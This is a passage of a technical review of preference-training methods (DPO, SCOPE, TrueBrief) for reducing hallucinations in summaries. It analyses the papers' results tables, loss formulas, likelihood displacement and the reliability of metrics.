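| XSum, DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 80.5 | 60.2 |
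| TL;DR, BART | 84.9 | 84.7 | 80.6 | 42.5 |
| TL;DR, GPT-J | 89.6 | 89.0 | 83.6 | 60.3 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA-3.2 | 91.4 | 90.6 | 90.7 | 83.7 |
| TL;DR, DeepSeek-R1 | 89.1 | 88.9 | 87.9 | 75.6 |

The first beam-search summary had the highest average in every row, but its lead over the second was only 0.1 to 1.4 points, so always marking the first as chosen would probably be little better than guessing. Random samples were much worse, by almost 19 points for LLaMA-3.2 on XSum.

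### The printed loss

The formula in the paper lacks the DPO loss's minus sign, so minimising it would favour the rejected summary. It also omits the reference model's log-probabilities. The appendices describe the metrics and prompts but not the loss. Since Ye and colleagues call their method DPO and cite the original paper, they most likely ran the standard version and simplified the formula carelessly.

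For these pairs, leaving out the reference model might not matter much. The reference model shifts each pair's margin by $\beta$ times the difference between the log-probabilities it assigns to the two summaries. The two best beam-search summaries are usually almost equally probable. If their log-probabilities under the reference model were $-9.0$ and $-9.4$, with $\beta = 0.1$ the shift would be only 0.04.

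### Results on four models

BART has 406 million parameters, GPT-J has 6 billion and LLaMA-3.2 has 3 billion. The fourth model, with 7 billion, is a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, trained on the outputs of that much larger reasoning model. Ye and colleagues trained all of BART's parameters but only small LoRA adapters for the others. The table gives AlignScore for summaries generated with beam search. "Human feedback" means reinforcement learning from people's overall preferences, which was possible for only three models on TL;DR.

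| Dataset and model | SFT | Human feedback | Fixed rule | Agreeing metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, BART | 61.9 | – | 62.0 | 86.6 |
| XSum, GPT-J | 59.7 | – | 53.5 | 75.8 |
| XSum, LLaMA-3.2 | 86.1 | – | 79.8 | 88.7 |
| XSum, DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5 | – | 81.3 | 83.2 |
| TL;DR, BART | 84.9 | 73.1 | 88.1 | 94.2 |
| TL;DR, GPT-J | 89.6 | 81.5 | 92.3 | 93.8 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA-3.2 | 91.4 | 90.2 | 86.4 | 93.5 |
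| TL;DR, DeepSeek-R1 | 89.1 | – | 89.7 | 90.9 |

The method improved on SFT in every row, but most of the gain came from BART and GPT-J, which rose by 13.6 points on average, compared with 1.8 for LLaMA-3.2 and DeepSeek-R1. The "SFT" baselines also differed, because BART and GPT-J had been trained on each dataset's reference summaries, while LLaMA-3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 had only their developers' general training and a prompt asking for a summary.

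This probably explains much of the 24.7-point gain for BART on XSum. BART had learned from XSum's references to add unsupported details, and preference training may mainly have taught it to stop. LLaMA-3.2 was not trained on those references in this experiment and already scored 86.1, about as high as BART after preference training.

DeepSeek-R1 improved the least. It writes out its reasoning before the summary, but the metrics score only the summary, so Ye and colleagues suspect that errors in the reasoning made the training signal noisy.

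Human feedback lowered AlignScore for all three models. The fixed rule lowered it in four of the eight rows, but this comparison puts the rule at a disadvantage because it uses similar pairs instead of the random samples the rule was designed for. In Choi and colleagues' own tests with random samples, the rule raised GPT-J's score by 1.25 points on XSum and 2.40 on TL;DR. The agreeing metrics still raised it more, by 16.1 and 4.2 points.

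The fixed rule does better on FactCC, which rose in all eight rows under the rule, by 7.4 points on average, compared with 12.5 with the agreeing metrics. These figures are comparable only within the paper. GPT-J's FactCC on TL;DR after SFT is 30.9 in this paper and 64.18 in Choi and colleagues' results, although its AlignScore is nearly the same in both.

### Testing the filter and the similarity

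Ye and colleagues also trained each model with one metric, and with both metrics but no filter. The means below cover all 16 combinations of four models, two datasets and two kinds of similar pair.

| Source of labels | Mean AlignScore | Settings below SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT) | 80.7 | – |
| SBERTScore | 83.7 | 6 |
| SummaC-Conv | 84.4 | 7 |
| Both, no filter | 86.3 | 0 |
| Both, with filter | 87.8 | 0 |

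Labelling preferences with a single metric was risky. Using SummaC-Conv alone to label pairs of beam-search summaries lowered GPT-J's score on XSum from 59.7 to 54.1. Labels from two metrics never led to a lower score than SFT, which is the best evidence for combining metrics.

Without the filter, a disputed pair seems to enter the data twice with opposite labels. The two copies then pull the DPO margin back towards zero, which trains the model to keep the ratio of the two summaries' probabilities at its starting value. Removing these pairs raised the score in 11 of the 16 settings and lowered it in five, including all four for BART and GPT-J on TL;DR. For GPT-J, the score on pairs of beam-search summaries fell from 95.6 to 93.7. The filter usually helps, but the paper's claim that it further improved performance is too general.

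The filter removed between 27% and 37% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. Ye and colleagues mention generating 1,000 pairs for labelling. If they generated no others, BART's large gain on XSum came from only the 700 or so pairs left after filtering.

The test of similarity used BART on XSum:

| Paired with the best beam-search summary | Similarity | Fixed rule | Agreeing metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
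| Second beam-search summary | 94.0 | 62.0 | 86.6 |
| Greedy summary | 82.6 | 36.3 | 86.1 |
| Random sample | 34.9 | 66.4 | 72.0 |

Labels from the metrics raised BART's score by 24 points with greedy summaries, where the fixed rule had failed badly. So similar pairs aren't harmful if the labels are good enough. The 66.4 comes from Choi and colleagues' experiment, so comparing it with 72.0 is less exact than the other comparisons.

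These results don't show that similarity itself helps, because BART's random samples were far less faithful than its other summaries. Pairs containing them were therefore easier as well as less alike, and Ye and colleagues suggest that BART learned little from them because the contrast was too obvious. Across all the models, pairs of beam-search summaries had a filtered mean of 87.7, no better than the 87.9 for the less similar pairs with greedy summaries. Ye and colleagues suggest that a similarity of about 0.7 may be enough.

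### Fewer errors and fewer details

GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' summaries with those of the other methods on 500 sources per dataset, judging overall quality as well as faithfulness. It preferred the trained models' summaries to the fixed rule's in all eight settings, with win rates from 52.0% to 80.0%. But against SFT, they won more than half the comparisons only for BART on XSum (51.4%), and their win rate fell to 39.0% for DeepSeek-R1 on XSum. Against human feedback, they won 39.2% to 42.8% of comparisons.

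With 500 comparisons, the margin of error is about four points, so five of the seven losses to SFT are probably real. The prompt should have given faithful summaries an advantage, because the judge had to choose the more faithful one if neither was good. Ye and colleagues' claim that their method maintains overall quality is therefore doubtful.

The judge's stated reasons suggest it preferred more detailed summaries. Ye and colleagues describe their own summaries as more abstract, with fewer details that could be wrong. They consider the omitted details excessive, but readers may need some of them, as with CPO's more general summaries.

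Ye and colleagues also had ChatGPT classify the errors in summaries from before and after training. Errors in nouns (including names and dates), predicates and quantities mostly became less frequent, and many more summaries had no errors. They don't claim a similar decline for intrinsic and extrinsic errors. Their prompt defines an intrinsic error as misinformation "present in the original text". Taken literally, this would count it as an error when a summary faithfully repeats a mistake in its source.

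### Could both metrics be wrong?

The filter assumes that two metrics seldom make the same mistake. Ye and colleagues found some support for this in 2024, when SBERTScore caught different kinds of error from entailment and question-answering metrics, and simple combinations did better than single metrics. But the share of discarded pairs can't show how accurate the remaining labels are. Here are two invented cases in which the metrics are equally accurate and disagree on 30% of pairs:

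| | Each metric correct | Both correct | Both wrong | Correct labels after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 82% | 67% | 3% | 95% |
| Many shared mistakes | 65% | 50% | 20% | 71% |

The filter would look equally strict in both cases, but in the second, more than a quarter of the training labels would be wrong. Having people check a few hundred pairs would help show which case is closer to the truth. Ye and colleagues reported using no human annotators in the *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2025) published with the paper.

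The two metrics are likely to make some of the same mistakes, because both compare a summary sentence with source sentences one at a time. "The Aurora left Bergen on Monday after engine repairs" combines two sentences of the ferry article, and neither fully supports it on its own. "The Aurora left Bergen on Monday with 210 passengers" nearly copies one of them. Both summaries are faithful, but both metrics would probably prefer the near-copy, and DPO would then teach the model to copy. Repeated training with the fixed rule had already led to more copying, and Ye and colleagues don't report how much their models copy.

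Similar pairs are also difficult for SummaC-Conv, which Ramprasad and Wallace found insensitive to minimal corrections of unfaithful summaries. They also trained a small classifier on surface features such as word overlap, then tested the metrics on summaries that it misclassified or classified with low confidence. SummaC-Conv did much worse on these summaries. AlignScore did better on the moderately difficult ones but also did poorly on the hardest.

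AlignScore wasn't used to label the pairs, so the models didn't train on it directly. But AlignScore, FactCC and SummaC-Conv all test entailment, and a model that learns to score well on one may score well on the others for the same superficial reasons. Choi and colleagues had avoided metrics in training because of this kind of risk, citing Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. ChatGPT's error counts are more independent evidence that the summaries improved, although a model can also reduce its errors by writing vaguer summaries.

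## SCOPE: preferring reference summaries over outputs mixed with ungrounded text

Ye and colleagues use metrics to determine which of two summaries is more faithful. A developer can avoid that step by deliberately making one summary less faithful. SCOPE, which Duong and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, takes this approach. It uses the dataset's reference as the chosen summary and generates the rejected one with a process that partly ignores the source.

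### Building the rejected summary

SCOPE needs a pre-trained model and a dataset of sources with reference summaries, which it splits in half. Training has two stages, with a generation step between them:

1. Fine-tune the model on the first half of the data with ordinary SFT.
2. For each source in the second half, generate an unfaithful summary by mixing the fine-tuned model with the original pre-trained one.
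3. Train the fine-tuned model with DPO on the second half, with the reference summary as chosen and the mixed one as rejected.

Using only half the data for SFT lowers AlignScore only slightly. LLaMA2-7B's validation AlignScore on XSum was 56.2 after training on half the data and 56.4 after training on all of it. On SAMSum, a dataset of messenger conversations with short summaries, the scores were 80.5 and 82.6.

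The mixing happens token by token. The fine-tuned model $p_{\theta_0}$ reads the source $x$, while the pre-trained model $p_{\text{LM}}$ sees only the summary written so far. A number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets how often the pre-trained model supplies the next token:

$$y_t^- \sim \begin{cases} p_{\text{LM}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t}^-) & \text{with probability } \alpha \\ p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{<t}^-) & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha \end{cases}$$

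In a 30-token summary with $\alpha = 0.5$, an average of 15 tokens come from the model that isn't given the source. The number falls between 10 and 20 in about 96% of summaries.

Far fewer than 15 of those tokens might be wrong. Suppose the summary of the ferry article has reached "The Aurora left" and the pre-trained model adds "port". The fine-tuned model adds "on", the pre-trained model adds "Sunday", and the fine-tuned model finishes with "after engine repairs". Two words came from the pre-trained model, which doesn't see the source, but only "Sunday" is false. The sentence stays fluent because each model continues from whatever the other has written.

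Duong and colleagues show examples of these mixtures for a table about Daniel Henry Chamberlain, who took office as the 76th governor of South Carolina in 1874. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the text states his office correctly but adds that he was the first governor elected by popular vote. At 0.4, it calls him the first woman elected as a governor in the United States. At 0.5, it says he became the 7th governor in 1974, and at 0.8 it is about a discovery by a Japanese amateur astronomer.

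### Scores on three datasets

The table compares four versions of LLaMA2-7B, giving AlignScore first and ROUGE-L second. The SFT model was trained on the full dataset. Context-aware decoding uses that model unchanged but, during generation, lowers the probability of tokens that would be likely even without the source. CLIFF is Cao and Wang's contrastive method, which Duong and colleagues adapted to this kind of model. In the PubMed task, the model summarises a medical article's conclusions from a description of the experiment.

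| Method | SAMSum | XSum | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on all the data | 80.66 / 45.20 | 56.25 / 34.92 | 46.89 / 24.58 |
| Context-aware decoding | 81.65 / 45.01 | 57.58 / 33.73 | 52.68 / 22.50 |
| CLIFF | 81.30 / 44.72 | 57.46 / 35.58 | 45.64 / 23.97 |
| SCOPE | 83.67 / 42.15 | 65.10 / 27.58 | 58.17 / 24.00 |

SCOPE had the highest AlignScore on every dataset. The paper's text gives the gain over SFT as "up to 8.8 points", but that is the XSum result. The paper's own figures show a larger gain on PubMed, of 11.3 points for this model and 11.8 for Mistral-7B. SCOPE's average gain across those two models and LLaMA2-13B was 2.2 points on SAMSum, 7.8 on XSum and 11.4 on PubMed.

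The SFT baseline was trained on the same reference summaries that SCOPE uses as chosen examples, so most of SCOPE's gain must come from the contrast with the rejected summaries.

Duong and colleagues chose $\alpha$ using AlignScore on validation data, which could favour SCOPE on that measure, but they tuned the other methods the same way. Other measures also improved. On XSum, LLaMA2-7B's FactCC score rose from 74.63 to 89.05 and its QuestEval score from 31.99 to 38.76.

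GPT-4 also compared each method's summaries with those of the SFT model and judged only which was more faithful. Each cell gives wins, ties and losses against SFT.

| Method | SAMSum | XSum | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | 21.7% / 62.3% / 16.0% | 43.0% / 18.4% / 38.7% | 53.8% / 11.9% / 34.3% |
| CLIFF | 25.9% / 45.7% / 28.5% | 50.6% / 12.0% / 37.4% | 41.7% / 17.4% / 40.8% |
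| SCOPE | 58.1% / 8.4% / 33.5% | 61.0% / 2.6% / 36.3% | 74.5% / 22.8% / 2.8% |

SCOPE's win rates look much better than the others partly because its summaries rarely tie. Leaving out ties, SCOPE won 63% of comparisons on both SAMSum and XSum, while context-aware decoding won 58% and 53%. So SCOPE changed the summaries a lot on those datasets, but GPT-4 rated its summaries worse in more than a third of the comparisons that didn't tie.

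The exception is PubMed, where SCOPE won 74.50% of comparisons and lost only 2.75%. Every other method lost at least 34% of its PubMed comparisons. The paper doesn't explain SCOPE's low loss rate, which would be worth checking before relying on it.

The human evaluation tested descriptions of Wikipedia tables, not summaries. Five annotators each judged 25 pairs of sentences, 125 pairs in total. They found SCOPE's description more faithful in 40.0% of cases and the SFT model's in 15.2%, and called 44.8% ties. SCOPE therefore won 50 comparisons and lost 19, a gap too large to put down to chance. GPT-4's judgements on the same kind of table were similar, with SCOPE winning 35% and losing 18%. This supports using GPT-4 to judge descriptions of short tables, but checking a sentence against a few table cells is much easier than checking it against an article.

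### How hard the rejected summary should be to spot

The value of $\alpha$ controls how easily the model can distinguish the rejected summary from the reference. Duong and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of both summaries during DPO and found the same three patterns on table descriptions and SAMSum.

| $\alpha$ | Chosen summary | Rejected summary | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
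| Too low | Becomes less probable | Becomes less probable | Repeated text, and lower scores |
| About 0.5 | Holds its probability | Falls gradually | Best faithfulness |
| Too high | Changes little | Falls abruptly | Nearly the same as after SFT |

The search for $\alpha$ covered only values between 0.4 and 0.6. The best value was 0.5 for all three models on XSum and 0.4 for all three on PubMed.

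When $\alpha$ is too high, the DPO loss falls quickly because the rejected text is obviously unrelated to the source, so the model can reject it without checking details such as dates against the article. The same problem may have affected Choi and colleagues, who trained GPT-J against near-gibberish, and Ye and colleagues, who paired BART's best summaries with random samples.

A low $\alpha$ is a problem partly because the preference labels can be wrong. At $\alpha = 0$, the rejected summary is an ordinary sample from the fine-tuned model, and nothing has been done to make it less faithful than the reference. On XSum it might easily be more faithful, since the references contain extrinsic hallucinations slightly more often than the outputs of models trained on them. DPO then trains the model to prefer a journalist's sentence to its own, which has little to do with faithfulness.

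To explain why both probabilities fall, one also has to look at how a training step on one text affects the probability of the other, because wrong or empty labels don't explain it by themselves.

### Why the chosen summary can lose probability

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this effect likelihood displacement, in which the preferred text becomes less probable even as the preference loss keeps improving. The paper treats it as benign if the probability goes to texts that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. For example, losing probability from "The Aurora left Bergen on Monday" to "The Aurora departed from Bergen on Monday" is benign, but losing it to the version with "Sunday" is catastrophic because the developer wanted to make that version less likely. The paper found catastrophic cases even when training on a single prompt with one-token answers.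 SCOPE's repeated text at low $\alpha$ would also count as catastrophic.

The DPO gradient shows how this can happen. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to raise the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected summaries fastest. A DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$. If the step is small, the log-probabilities change by roughly

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) \approx c\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l) \approx c\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big),$$

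where $c$ is a positive number that depends on the step size, $\beta$ and the gradient weight. The overlap $g_w \cdot g_l$ appears in both. When it is large, pushing the rejected summary down drags the chosen one down too, because the same parameters support both. Here are two invented cases in which $g_w$ has length 1 and $g_l$ has length 2:

| Cosine between $g_w$ and $g_l$ | Overlap | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Gain in the difference |
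|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | $+0.6c$ | $-3.6c$ | $4.2c$ |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | $-0.6c$ | $-2.4c$ | $1.8c$ |

In both cases the gap between the two summaries widens, so the loss improves. In the second, the chosen summary becomes less probable.

Yuan and colleagues named this "gradient entanglement" in 2024. *ChainPrune* (2026), a paper on shortening models' written reasoning, uses it to explain why DPO worsened reasoning when the chosen answers were the shorter ones. Gradient entanglement also fits SCOPE's results. A low $\alpha$ gives two plausible summaries of one source, whose gradients should overlap a lot, while a high $\alpha$ gives texts with little in common. Duong and colleagues didn't measure the gradients, though, so this explanation is likely but untested.

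The formula also helps to explain why Ye and colleagues could train on very similar pairs without a collapse. The chosen summary's probability falls only if the overlap exceeds $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, which is impossible if the two gradients have the same length. Similar wording is therefore not enough to cause a fall unless the rejected summary also has a longer gradient than the chosen one. Two top beam-search summaries are almost equally probable, so their gradients may well be about the same length.

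*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews two other explanations. One concerns the average log-ratio over texts that the reference model itself would write:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta\big) \le 0.$$

The KL divergence measures how far apart two models' probabilities are, and it is never negative. So whenever training changes the model, texts generated by the old model lose log-probability on average. The analysis concludes that DPO inevitably makes chosen responses less probable. That conclusion is too strong, because the whole drop could come from the rejected texts, and because the average doesn't apply to chosen texts that the model didn't generate. SCOPE's chosen summaries are human-written, and their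 probability held steady at $\alpha = 0.5$.

The other explanation is the squeezing effect. When DPO lowers the probability of a rejected response, the freed probability goes mostly to the text that was already most likely, and other texts, including good ones, become less likely. This could explain the repetition at low $\alpha$, since a model that puts nearly all its probability on the likeliest next token can easily get stuck in a loop.

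The fall also extends beyond the training pairs. *DPO-Shift* compared models before and after DPO on test data and found that chosen and rejected responses had both become much less probable.

### Keeping the chosen summary probable

The most common remedy adds an SFT term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

In the worked example for DPO, chosen log-ratios of $+2$ and $-1$ gave the same loss. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the added term raises the loss by 0.3 in the second case relative to the first, so training favours keeping the chosen summary probable. Xu and colleagues included the same kind of term in their translation method.

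*Learning from Self Critique and Refinement for Faithful LLM Summarization* (Hu, Koppula and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Apple that uses this loss. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes several summaries of a document. It then breaks each summary into single facts, checks them against the document and rewrites the summary to fix any that lack support. The rewritten version of the least faulty draft becomes the chosen summary, and the most faulty draft becomes the rejected one. MiniCheck, a classifier that tests whether a document supports a text, scored the summaries from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.701 to 0.761 on XSum and from 0.437 to 0.523 on SAMSum.

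The extra term suits Hu and colleagues' method better than it would suit SCOPE, because they apply it to summaries that the model has already corrected. In SCOPE, it would mean further SFT on reference summaries, including the unfaithful ones.

Other researchers instead weaken the penalty on the rejected response. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* proposes one such method and reports that it greatly reduces the squeezing effect.

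SCOPE may not need either change if $\alpha$ is chosen well. Duong and colleagues replaced DPO with ORPO, a loss that includes an SFT term and needs no reference model. On table descriptions, SFT alone scored 46.0 on an entailment measure, compared with 49.9 for SCOPE with DPO and 49.3 for SCOPE with ORPO.

### When the reference is unfaithful too

SCOPE labels every reference summary as the better one, but most XSum references contain something the article doesn't support, so DPO can reward unsupported additions.

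The scores suggest that errors in the references do less harm than one might expect. DPO learns from the difference between two summaries, so the reference only has to be more faithful than the summary it is paired with. A reference with one invented name is still much closer to the article than a text in which half the tokens came from a model that wasn't given the article. Across the pairs, the chosen text depends more on the source than the rejected text does, and a model trained on them can learn to depend on the source even more than the references do.

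Training on XSum to prefer the reference summaries made the models' outputs less similar to the references. ROUGE-L fell from 34.92 to 27.58 for LLaMA2-7B and from 36.25 to 24.61 for Mistral. Duong and colleagues suggest that the model is moving away from habits learned in SFT and avoiding irrelevant text. A model that stops guessing details also loses the ROUGE-L points it got from guesses that happened to match the reference.

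A less favourable explanation is that the model scores this way because it quotes the article. Duong and colleagues observe that SCOPE's XSum summaries tend to quote directly, which XSum's references seldom do, so quoting would lower ROUGE-L while raising AlignScore. Scoring the model only against references that annotators had found fully supported would help to separate the two explanations, because a model that had merely stopped guessing should lose little ROUGE-L on those.

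Lowering $\beta$ raises SCOPE's AlignScore but lowers its ROUGE-L. On XSum, $\beta = 5$, which keeps the model close to its starting point, gave an AlignScore of 57.45 and a ROUGE-L of 33.84. At 0.1, the value used in the main experiments, the scores were 65.37 and 30.66. The loss in ROUGE-L can be much smaller than this, as on PubMed, where LLaMA2-7B gained 11.3 points of AlignScore and lost only 0.6 of ROUGE-L.

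The published examples are a reason for some caution about the gains. One article reports that the footballer Fischer, a Denmark international, is joining Middlesbrough. The SFT model named a different Danish player, Nicklas Bendtner, and got an AlignScore of 0.4. SCOPE's summary scored 82.65, but it called the player "Nicky Fischer" and mentioned an undisclosed fee, though the article gives no first name and mentions no fee. In another example, SCOPE's summary states that hospital trusts under review had above-average death rates. The article only introduces a table of the figures and explains how to read them, yet the summary scored 90.87. GPT-4 preferred SCOPE's version in both cases, and rightly in the first, but a summary can be better than the SFT model's and still be unfaithful.

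A further experiment casts doubt on training with XSum's references at all. Duong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and had it summarise XSum articles. Its AlignScore was 84.70, almost 20 points higher than SCOPE reached after training on XSum itself. Applying SCOPE to the Alpaca data raised the score only to 86.59. SCOPE seems to have recovered about a third of the faithfulness lost by training on XSum's references. The Alpaca model's ROUGE-L was just 19.46, so its summaries were quite different from the references, and a publisher who wants XSum's house style can't get it this way. For faithfulness alone, though, a general instruction-following model was the better starting point.

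### Tests by other researchers

Two groups have since trained newer models with SCOPE as a baseline for their own methods. Si, Zhao and colleagues applied it to instruction-tuned models on XSum in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*. They counted a summary as faithful only if MiniCheck found support for every statement. The share of faithful summaries rose from 64.2% to 70.3% for LLaMA-3-8B and from 63.4% to 68.3% for Qwen2.5-7B.

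These gains are over the original instruction-following models, not over models fine-tuned on XSum, which makes them more impressive than the LLaMA2 results might suggest. They may be partly due to length. Models trained on XSum learn to write a single sentence, and a summary with fewer statements is more likely to pass a test that every statement must pass.

In *REFO*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested SCOPE on question answering and got much worse results. LLaMA-3-8B's score on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage, fell from 88.2% to 68.8%. Its score on FollowBench, which counts how many successively harder levels of an instruction a model can satisfy, fell from 2.75 to 0.16. Some scores rose, including one that went from 33.7% to 63.8% on passages that contradict common knowledge in several places.

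Wang and colleagues attribute SCOPE's weakness to the quality of the data a model can generate for itself. The SFT stage could be just as responsible, since fine-tuning on one narrow task often makes a model worse at following other instructions. Duong and colleagues saw no such damage with the broad Alpaca data, where the average score on five general benchmarks was 49.4 with plain SFT and 49.6 with SCOPE. But those benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning through multiple-choice questions, so a loss in instruction following might not have shown up in the scores.

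## TrueBrief: inserting errors into good summaries to train small models

SCOPE leaves the errors in a rejected summary to chance, but in *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong of the bank JPMorgan Chase control them. They take a good summary, change its names and dates, and add unsupported details to some of its sentences. The original is the chosen summary and the edited version is the rejected one. The method is for small language models, which an organisation can run on its own computers when regulation or security rules out sending documents to an outside provider.

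*Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization* (2023) had already applied the same basic idea to clinical notes. *TrueBrief* adds control over the kind and amount of error, and tests the training on models of different sizes.

### From a good summary to a rejected one

The editing has three steps:

1. Extract the named entities in the summary, such as people, places and dates, with the software library spaCy.
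2. Ask a language model for a "close but different" value for each entity, and swap some of these values into the summary.
3. Have Llama-3.1-8B paraphrase one or more sentences, adding details as it does so.

Here is an invented summary of the ferry article at each stage:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Good summary (chosen) | The Aurora left Bergen on Monday. Engineers had repaired its engine. |
| After the entity swap | The Aurora left Stavanger on Tuesday. Engineers had repaired its engine. |
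| One sentence paraphrased | The Aurora left Stavanger on Tuesday. Engineers had repaired its ageing engine after weeks of complaints. |
| Both sentences paraphrased | The Aurora set out from Stavanger on Tuesday in calm seas, to the relief of its crew. Technicians had restored its ageing engine after weeks of complaints. |

The paraphrasing prompt instructs the model to preserve the sentence's meaning and invites it to add relevant details, but doesn't request false ones. The model sees only that sentence, so any details it adds are unsupported unless they happen to match the source. It could also reword the sentence without adding anything unsupported. Lakara and colleagues say they made sure that every rejected summary contained a hallucination, but they report no human check of the edits. A check would have been useful, since Mishra and colleagues' annotators accepted only about half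 of GPT-4's inserted errors as real hallucinations.

*TrueBrief* classes the swapped entities as intrinsic hallucinations and the added details as extrinsic ones. "Stavanger" contradicts the article, but a model can reject it simply because the word never appears there, without working out which port the ferry left. CLIFF's swaps used wrong names from the article itself, which are harder to catch.

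### Which errors to insert

Lakara and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, on different mixtures of errors. "Light" additions affect one sentence and "heavy" ones affect at least half. The faithfulness score is the share of a summary's statements that the source supports, according to GPT-4o.

| Inserted errors | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| Entities | 0.71 |
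| Entities and heavy additions | 0.71 |
| Entities and light additions | 0.77 |
| Entities, light and heavy additions | 0.74 |

With no inserted errors, the chosen and rejected summaries would be identical, so DPO would have nothing to learn from. The 0.73 in the first row is therefore presumably the SFT score, which is the same in the main experiment.

Swapping entities didn't help by itself, which is consistent with Feng and colleagues' argument that large language models seldom confuse names. The gain came only with light additions, which are more like the plausible extra details that these models write.

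Some errors fall outside both types. In one of the paper's examples, a generated summary describes a musician's legal settlement with a photographer. In the summary, the musician apologised during their handshake, but in the article they shook hands after the apology. The summary also mentions earlier settlements with "photographers", while the article reports only this one. Neither editing step would reliably produce a mistake about the order of events.

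According to the paper, heavy additions do harm because they let the model learn style instead of faithfulness. The sentences in the last row of the ferry table, for example, are longer and more ornate than those in the original, and a model can learn to avoid that style without checking the summary against the article. When only one sentence changes, the errors make up more of the difference between the two summaries.

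This is plausible, given how the DPO gradient works, but the experiment doesn't separate style from the amount of error. A simple control would be to have Llama-3.1-8B also paraphrase the chosen summary, without adding anything, so that both summaries shared its style. If heavy additions still did worse, style couldn't be the main reason.

Related studies give the approach some support. Mishra and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 often rewrote whole sentences when asked to edit. This reduced the benefit of SALT, the loss that penalises only the words unique to the rejected summary, because the two summaries became hard to match up, which is a problem for SALT in particular. In *Teaching with Lies* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model did better when the rejected answers were carefully selected hallucinations than when they were a language model's ordinary failed answers. However, that model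 was learning to detect hallucinations rather than write summaries.

Chance could also explain much of the pattern. The appendix gives a standard deviation of 0.04 for the 0.77, but not what varied between repeats. If each mixture had three training runs with that much variation, the gap between 0.77 and 0.71 would be about 1.8 standard errors, and the gap between 0.77 and 0.74 would be less than one. So the experiment gives only weak evidence that light additions are best.

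### Small models or a low ceiling?

The main experiment compares SFT and DPO on four sizes of Qwen2.5. The standard deviations come from the appendix.

| Parameters | Before training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 ± 0.01 | 0.73 ± 0.00 | 0.77 ± 0.04 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 ± 0.03 | 0.84 ± 0.03 | 0.86 ± 0.02 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 ± 0.01 | 0.93 ± 0.01 | 0.93 ± 0.01 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 0.96 ± 0.00 |

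DPO's advantage over SFT shrinks from 0.04 to nothing as the models grow. Lakara and colleagues conclude that preference training helps small models most. But for the two smallest models, the advantage is no larger than DPO's own standard deviation.

The size of the largest gain is also uncertain, because the appendix gives the smallest model a faithfulness score of 0.74 before training and 0.75 after SFT. DPO's advantage would then be only 0.02, the same as for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table's figures are probably right, because the paper also reports a "balanced score", the average of faithfulness and completeness, of 0.62 for the smallest model after SFT. That fits a faithfulness score of 0.73, whereas 0.75 would give a balanced score of 0.63.

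Even if the trend is real, model size may not be the cause. The score can't exceed 1, and in practice its ceiling is lower. Lakara and colleagues tested the score on RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs in which people have marked the hallucinations. The 651 summaries without hallucinations averaged 0.97, and the 185 with hallucinations averaged 0.81. If 0.97 is about the best a faithful model can score, the 7-billion-parameter model had almost no room to improve.

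The next table treats 0.97 as the ceiling and shows how much of the remaining gap DPO closed.

| Parameters | Gap after SFT | Gain from DPO | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.24 | 0.04 | 17% |
| 1.5 billion | 0.13 | 0.02 | 15% |
| 3 billion | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 7 billion | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0% |

The two smaller models closed about the same share of the gap. If the larger models had closed that share too, their scores would have risen by only about 0.006 and 0.002, which rounding to two decimals could hide. The results are therefore equally consistent with a benefit that stays proportionally constant and one that disappears as models get larger.

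Other experiments show that larger models can still gain from preference training when they have room to improve. Hu and colleagues made the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 more faithful on XSum. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on data that included synthetic hallucinations. The hallucination rate of Qwen3-8B fell from 42.4% to 8.4%. They measured general factuality rather than faithfulness to a source, but a gain of that size makes it unlikely that preference training stops working at a few billion parameters.

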